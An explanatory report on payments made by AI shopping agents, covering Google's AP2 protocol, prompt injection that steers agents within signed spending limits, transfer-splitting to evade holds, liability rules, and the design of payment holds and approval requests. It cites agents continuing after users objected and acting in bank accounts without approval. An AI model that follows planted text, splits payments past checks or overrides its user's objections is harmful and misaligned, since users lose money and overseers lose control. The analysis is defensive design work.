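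The last attack needed only one factual claim about stock or about how two products were related. Such a claim is hard to filter out because it is close to ordinary salesmanship. *AgentLAB* (2026) found a similar effect from persuasive claims in search results and on product pages. Agents that had chosen almost the cheapest suitable item in a shop without these claims chose items two to three times as expensive when the claims were present. In one case, the agent spent $49.99 when the lowest price it had seen was $13.71.

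Researchers measured these rates using attacks they designed, and the AP2 studies tested small or older models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a typical purchase goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 of the dishonest-seller tasks in Chen and colleagues' test, which suggests that stronger models resist some kinds of manipulation much better. But those tasks mostly involved false prices and repeated bills, not text written to take control of the agent.

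AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the signed limits to contain the damage. If planted text persuades the sneaker agent to spend $250, the credential provider should reject the payment. But if a user has allowed several models up to $200 and the text steers the agent from a $120 pair to a $199 pair, every check passes and she pays $79 more. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that version 0.2's mandates protect a transaction after signing, but not the messages and web pages that shaped it beforehand. The paper lists 48 threats in all.

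The $200 limit may also fail to cap total spending, because it applies to each payment separately. Under AP2's rules, the agent's software should not sign a second purchase with the same mandate unless a receipt shows that the first was rejected, and the AI model must not be able to tamper with those receipts. Credential providers and card networks may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If the agent's software fails and nobody else checks, a hijacked agent could buy three pairs for $597.

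### From credit cards to stablecoins

Google designed AP2's first version for pull payments, such as cards. Bank transfers, including instant systems like Brazil's Pix, are on its roadmap. AP2 also has a working sample for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to match the value of a currency such as the dollar.

Many agents that pay in stablecoins use x402, a protocol named after the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required." When an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the site delivers the data. A site can charge a tenth of a cent this way, which card fees would make impractical.

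The table ranks the means of payment from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Means of payment | Before the money moves | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The bank has a few seconds to decline | The bank can reverse the payment through the card network for months, and the user can usually withhold the disputed amount |
| Debit card | The same | The card network offers the same reversal, but the money has already left her account |
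| Ordinary bank transfer | The bank can cancel until it sends the money | The bank can ask for the money back, but usually needs the recipient's consent or a court order |
| Instant transfer | The bank has seconds | The same, except that a thief may have emptied the account within minutes |
| Stablecoin | The user can stop the payment only before the agent signs and sends it | The seller can choose to send a refund; some issuers can freeze stolen tokens, but that does not return them |

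The ranking covers reversal only, not refunds that banks pay out of their own money, as they do for APP fraud in Britain.

Even a credit card doesn't help much with the most ordinary failure, in which the agent misunderstands the user and an honest shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered. The user has no clear ground for a chargeback, so she has to rely on the shop's return policy, such as the 30-day one in the sneaker sample. She can't return a nonrefundable flight booked for the wrong date or a data file that the agent has already read.

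Small payments limit the harm from stablecoins for now. If an agent pays $0.001 twice, nobody needs a dispute process. The risk grows with the balance in the wallet, because an attacker who takes control of the agent could try to send all of it in one transfer. A user can limit that loss by keeping little money in the wallet.

### Who bears the loss

Version 0.1 of AP2 included a guide to the evidence that parties could use in common disputes, but left each payment network to set its own liability terms. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves dispute handling out of scope. The right-hand column below is inferred from ordinary card rules.

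| What went wrong | What the records show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong item and the user approved the final order | Her approval of that item | The user, unless the shop takes it back |
| The agent chose badly within her signed limits | An order that meets the limits | The user, unless the shop takes it back |
| The agent broke a signed limit and nobody stopped it | A mismatch between the limit and the order | Probably the company that failed to check |
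| Planted text steered the agent within her limits | An order that meets the limits | Unsettled, but the user starts out with the loss |
| A thief took over her account and used her agent | Unusual login or signing data | The bank or the shop, as with other stolen cards |
| The shop never delivered | A payment without proof of delivery | The shop, through a chargeback |

Signed mandates help the user if the agent breaks a limit, but they help the shop in nearly every other case. Without a mandate, a cardholder who says she never ordered the sneakers may win because the shop can't prove otherwise. A mandate lets the shop show that she approved that model at up to $200. This helps against false claims, but it also weakens the complaint of a user whose agent followed her written limits and ignored what she had told it in conversation. The AI company may be the only party with a record of that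 conversation.

The card networks have said more about how to identify agents than about who pays for agents' mistakes. Mastercard requires agents to be registered and verified before they can pay, according to *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026), which also notes that the industry had yet to work out liability. Visa executive T. Ramachandran, quoted in Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура*, said that companies must assume errors will happen and build safeguards around them. The article points out that the AI platform becomes a fifth party in disputes that used to involve the customer, the merchant and their two banks. None of the Visa and Mastercard announcements described above specifies whether the AI company would have to pay.

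### An agent under the US definition of an unauthorized transfer

American law gives consumers only limited protection for debit cards and bank transfers. Regulation E generally protects a consumer from unauthorized transfers, which are those that someone else initiated without actual authority and that brought her no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person she gave her card, password or other means of access to, unless she has told her bank that this person may no longer use it.

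The official commentary on the rule covers people who exceed their instructions. If a woman lends her nephew a debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $300, she is liable for the full $300. An AI agent that overspends with her card details seems to be in much the same position as the nephew. She also receives whatever it bought, which may count as a benefit.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A bank could defeat the user's claim by arguing either that she initiated the payment herself with a tool, as if she had mistyped an amount in her banking app, or that the AI company initiated it with access she had provided.

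The user has a better case if an attacker hijacked the agent, because the attacker is a person, he had no authority, and she gained nothing. But unlike a thief who tricks her into revealing her password, a prompt injector may never obtain her login or card details, because he only has to get the agent to use them. Her bank could say that the agent made the payment with the access she gave it. She could reply that the attacker initiated it through her agent, just as a thief might operate her hacked laptop. Both readings are plausible, but hers fits the purpose of the rule better.

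In the attack where an agent fetches somebody else's payment credentials, the transfer is unauthorized because that person never gave the agent access.

Regulation Z also protects credit card holders only from unauthorized use, and it treats use with apparent authority as authorized. If a cardholder set up an agent with her card and the shop reasonably believed that the agent could buy for her, her bank may refuse to treat the purchase as unauthorized. If the payment comes from a stablecoin wallet that she or her agent controls directly, there may be no bank to complain to.

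### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

Britain and the European Union also wrote their payment rules for people who give their own orders, so applying the rules to agents requires interpretation. Under these rules, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. A user could argue that she consented to buying sneakers, not to a transfer to a stranger. Her bank could reply that by connecting the agent to her account, she consented to any payment it ordered.

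If the bank is right, a British user may qualify for neither of two protections. The refund rules for APP fraud cover customers whom a fraudster tricks into paying, but in a prompt injection the attacker tricks the agent without the customer's knowledge. If the customer paid by credit card, section 75 might make the lender liable for a false product claim that misled the agent, unless an AI company collected the money and passed it on.

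European law also normally ties a customer's authentication of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. A user who authorizes an agent to spend "up to €200" at any of several shops has not approved a specific amount or payee. Visa says its passkeys help banks comply with the authentication rules, and its European purchases link each payment to a specific instruction.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers only phishing, so it would seldom help a user whose agent is hijacked. The agent may have read planted text on a genuine site and revealed no login details.

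Test cases may take a while to arrive. There are few well-documented public cases of consumers losing money because their agents paid the wrong person or bought the wrong thing. The main reason is probably that agents still make few payments, but some losses may also be hard to identify. A bank that refunds a payment by a hijacked agent may record it as ordinary card fraud, and a user who paid $199 for sneakers may never learn that her agent had first chosen the $120 pair.

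## Designing delays for payments ordered by AI agents

A hold on an agent's payment can give the user time to stop a mistake before it leads to a dispute over who bears the loss. But banks designed their holds for human payers. An agent loses little by waiting and can place many small orders in seconds. Planted text can deceive it as a scammer's story deceives a person, and its user may not know that it has paid someone.

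### How an agent differs from a human payer

A payment hold disrupts an agent less than a person standing in a shop or worrying about a deadline, because the agent can work on something else. *Right to History* (2026), a research design for controlling agents, puts selected actions on hold until a person responds, while the agent continues with its other tasks. But the user may still need the goods by Friday, and an agent that has to buy data in the middle of a task can't finish the task without it.

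Agents are harder to protect because they act quickly. An agent can send 30 small transfers before its user looks at her phone. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol with daily, weekly and monthly budgets for agents, acknowledges that a burst of orders could use up the rest of a day's budget within seconds.

Planted text can also cause large losses. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that in May 2026 an attacker tricked AI systems into sending about $200,000 in cryptocurrency, then sold it and deleted the account used for the trick. Asking a deceived agent to confirm a payment is as useless as asking a deceived customer. But the agent's user can give a more reliable answer than someone in the middle of a romance scam, because she has usually not heard the attacker's story and nobody has coached her to mislead the bank.

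A user can cancel a payment during a delay only if she knows about it, and the kind of alert that exposes a stolen card may not tell her enough. If she asked her agent to find a birthday present, she may not recognize the shop or know what the present cost. Her bank may be unable to help, because it can see what the agent spent but not what she authorized. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at an industry conference in November discussed how banks could check what a user authorized.

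### Holding only the risky payments

Suppose an agent orders a $3,000 bank transfer to a payee its user has never paid, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker has hijacked the agent. If one has, a hold gives the user a 60% chance of cancelling in time to save money she could not recover later. The hold therefore saves an average of 0.001 × 0.6 × $3,000, or $1.80. If the delay causes a genuine user the equivalent of 50 cents of inconvenience, the hold is worthwhile.

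The table compares this transfer with two other payments, using the same 60% and 50 cents. All the probabilities are invented.

| Payment | Chance of hijack | Recoverable without a hold | Average saving from a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 transfer to a new payee | 1 in 1,000 | Nothing | $1.80 |
| $3,000 credit card payment to a new shop | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | $0.18 |
| $60 purchase from a known shop | 1 in 10,000 | Nothing | $0.0036 |

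Only the transfer justifies a hold, because for the $60 purchase the inconvenience is about 140 times the saving. A bank would therefore do best to hold payments that combine several risks, such as a new payee, a large sum and an irreversible payment method.

People seem to want extra care with payments that are hard to reverse. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, were happy to delegate routine steps but wanted to make hard-to-reverse financial decisions themselves. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), British regulators report that consumers worry far more about an unauthorized payment they can't undo than about a bad café recommendation.

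Holding every payment to a new payee would make an agent less useful, because much of its value comes from finding unfamiliar sellers. An agent that compares 50 shops will often choose one its user has never heard of. If every new shop triggered a hold, the user might as well buy from shops they already know. Limiting holds to large or irreversible payments avoids most of these delays, but attackers can then keep their payments below the size threshold.

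### Counting payments together

If a bank holds only payments of $100 or more to new payees, a hijacked agent can avoid the hold by sending $3,000 as 30 payments of $99 and one of $30.

Suppose the bank adds up payments to new payees over 24 hours and holds any payment that takes the total above $300. The first three payments go through and total $297. The fourth would bring the total to $396, so the bank holds it and the 27 that follow. If the user cancels them, she loses $297 instead of $3,000. The average saving is 0.001 × 0.6 × $2,703, or $1.62, nearly as much as from holding a single large transfer.

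The bank should send one notice about all 28 payments. If each notice caused 50 cents of inconvenience, 28 separate notices would cause $14 of inconvenience.

A limit for each payee would be much weaker, since the attacker could spread the payments across 31 accounts. A 24-hour limit also lets an attacker take $297 a day and collect the full $3,000 in 11 days, so the bank needs a weekly or monthly limit as well. If the agent starts other agents, those agents have to share its limit. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, describes software that stops a program from copying one $1 budget into many.

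Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate losses of $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every purchase passed the checks on individual orders, and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A shared budget prevented this in every run. In a separate test, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments. All of them passed the individual checks, but the shared budget let through only $459,000.

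The shared budget also blocked legitimate orders. It let through only 14% of those that followed the price alert, although each agent had permission to buy. A bank's limit could similarly block a family booking flights, a hotel and a car in one evening. The user could raise the limit before the trip, but an attacker who struck that week would also benefit. A bank can count only the payments it sees, so an agent that also has a stablecoin wallet can spend more than the bank's limit.

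### Who sends the notice and who can release the payment

The bank should notify the user through a channel the agent can't read or change. Email is a poor choice if the agent manages her inbox, because a hijacked agent could delete the alert. A message in her banking app is safer if the agent can't access the app.

The agent shouldn't write the notice either. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reports experiments in which text from outside companies steered agents' recommendations and made the options those companies favored more likely to be authorized. If a hijacked agent describes a $3,000 transfer as "final payment for your kitchen cabinets," a user who is renovating her kitchen may approve it. She is then in much the same position as any other scam victim, because the agent has passed the attacker's story on to her.

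A notice from the bank may contain only a name and an amount, and the user may cancel a genuine payment because she doesn't recognize it. The bank could add the agent's explanation, clearly labeled as the agent's, but she might believe it even if it is wrong. It would be better to show the user her original request, if the payment system passes it to the bank.

Only the user should be able to release the payment. A bank can't enforce this if the agent logs in with the user's password, because the agent can then confirm its own orders. By October 2026, leading US banks had found unapproved agents in customers' accounts, sometimes acting independently of their instructions, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* notes that the claim comes from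 unnamed sources at the banks. Many banks now let certain agents see an account but not move money. An agent that pays needs its own login, with permission to order payments but not to release them.

The user also needs a way to cancel without going through the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined incidents in which people failed to stop an agent. In 25 of 42 such incidents involving agents with little autonomy, the agent carried on or made matters worse after the user objected.

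Link, Stripe's digital wallet, already separates ordering from approval. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent requests a specific amount for a specific seller, the user approves the request, and Link gives the agent a single-use payment credential. In its instructions for using Link, Nous Research tells its Hermes agent that it "cannot self-approve." Stripe says Meta's personal agent, Muse, also pays through Link and asks for approval of every purchase.

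If customers must approve every purchase, they lose much of the convenience of using an agent, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out. It suggests that a European exemption for trusted payees might let customers approve certain merchants in advance. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says the company plans to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent can pay without asking. As with India's proposed whitelist, a waiting period for newly added merchants would make advance approval safer.

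### How carefully people review requests

These designs depend on the user's attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent during a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions. Seven went beyond its task, including attempts to buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

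One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money and three other kinds of action.

| | Asked about everything | AI model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
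| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Blocked actions beyond the task | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved most of the agent's requests. Writing the rules may have made them feel safe, but the study did not test that. The result suggests that firm limits protect people better than approval requests do, although Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended and nobody was spending real money.

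The 60% in the first group matches the cancellation rate assumed for the $3,000 transfer. But those participants answered only 18 requests, and people who answer many more may become careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests, though most are probably for safe, routine commands.

According to Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify replacing human review as the default.

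A payment is easier to understand than a computer command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval request didn't make the command's effect clear. In another 80 or so, the user had turned on automatic approval. But payments can still confuse people. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants checked an agent's work in 40 trials and missed an error in five of them, including two hotel bookings.

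People's reports of their own carefulness are less reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them.

If the user caught only 13.6% of hijacked payments, holding the $3,000 transfer would save an average of 41 cents, less than the 50 cents of inconvenience. At 5%, it would save 15 cents. Unnecessary holds can therefore make the necessary ones useless. An attacker could exploit this by triggering dozens of requests and hiding the fraudulent one among them. *AESP* acknowledges that its design has no defense against this, so a bank would have to limit the number of requests or group them.

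Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking about each payment. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although many of those rejections probably concern quality rather than danger. A wallet could ask the user once to approve a weekend trip costing up to $1,400, then hold only payments outside that plan.

### When the user doesn't answer

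A hold also needs a default for when the user doesn't respond, and existing designs disagree about it:

| | What waits | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Link's wallet for agents | The payment credential | The agent can't pay |
| Amazon's Auto Buy | The shipment, for 24 hours | Amazon ships the order |
| *Right to History* | The action on hold | The system rejects it when time runs out |

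With Auto Buy, a customer sets a target price and Amazon's shopping agent orders the product when the price falls that far. She then has 24 hours to cancel before it ships, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*. A request can stay active for six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, so she may have forgotten it by the time the order goes through. The harm is limited because the service buys one unit of each item and covers only products that Amazon ships itself, according to Slickdeals. But she can have up to 200 active requests, and a big sale could trigger many of them on the same day.

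Automatic release is much riskier for an irreversible transfer. As with Singapore's 24-hour hold, a thief gets the money if the user is asleep or traveling and misses the notice.

If the user never sees the notice, cancelling the $3,000 transfer saves an average of $3 (a 0.001 chance of a hijack × $3,000). Cancelling is therefore the better default only if blocking a genuine payment would cost her less than about $3. That might be true of a deposit on a sofa that the agent can order again tomorrow, but not of rent. If warning signs raise the chance of a hijack to 1 in 100, the break-even cost rises to about $30. The bank could therefore release unanswered payments by default and cancel those that look especially suspicious.

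### Undoing what an agent has done

Many holds would be unnecessary if agents could reverse their transactions, and researchers are trying to build this ability into them. *SagaLLM* (2025) and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) both use compensating actions, which cancel the effects of earlier ones. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel for a conference, but then finds that the conference is full. It can use its log to cancel the hotel and then the flight.

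When an agent books a hotel or a flight, the hotel or airline decides whether to refund the money. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if it would cost too much. A stablecoin payment to a thief meets that definition. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to undo anything, and even fewer included a way to undo effects in the outside world, such as payments.

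This research could also help wallets decide which payments to hold. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an action is before the agent takes it. A wallet using a similar score could let a refundable $400 fare through and hold a nonrefundable one.

### Limits and liability instead of delay

Delays may be less necessary if the user has already signed strict limits on what the agent can buy. If she authorizes only one pair of sneakers from one shop for up to $200, an attacker has little to gain. She can also give the agent a separate account with a small balance, as Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends. For small stablecoin payments, *Hardening x402* (2026) proposes capping each payment and each day's spending, with software that blocks any payment that would exceed either cap.

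Liability rules could cover the remaining losses. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Visa requires companies that run payment agents to verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions, and keep records. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. A duty to refund such losses would give AI companies a reason to prevent them, as it does for British banks, and the companies could decide which payments to delay.

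This is a good argument against delaying most everyday purchases, particularly those made by credit card. It is weaker for large, open-ended tasks. A user who asks an agent to manage a kitchen renovation may have to authorize $10,000 for suppliers she can't name in advance, and an attacker could take $3,000 without breaking her limits. Louck and colleagues note that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a record of what the user authorized, helps with disputes but does not prevent bad payments. Liability is also unsettled. In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, described its allocation as unclear and inefficient, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

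A more practical objection is that a delay can make a time-sensitive purchase fail. An agent may spend weeks looking for a cheap flight and then lose the fare during a two-hour hold. If one hold in 20 causes the user to miss a fare that would have saved $80, the average cost is $4 per hold, more than twice the $1.80 that the hold saves.

Sometimes the seller can reserve the goods during the delay. In the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposal for refundable stablecoin payments, the seller's system reserves the stock or appointment and fixes the price before the buyer's agent authorizes the payment. If the agent doesn't authorize it in time, the system cancels the reservation. The user could review the purchase before the reservation expires. But not every seller can reserve goods before payment, and those that can may lose sales if agents reserve more than they buy.

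Escrow lets the order go ahead at once while a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. It suits a buyer who can't wait, but an attacker posing as a seller would probably insist on direct payment.

Attackers can also invent deadlines, so an agent that could skip the hold for urgent purchases would skip it for fraudulent ones too. The user could instead exempt her usual airline from the hold before she starts looking for a flight. Payment to an unknown seller offering a low fare would still be delayed, so she would occasionally miss a real bargain.
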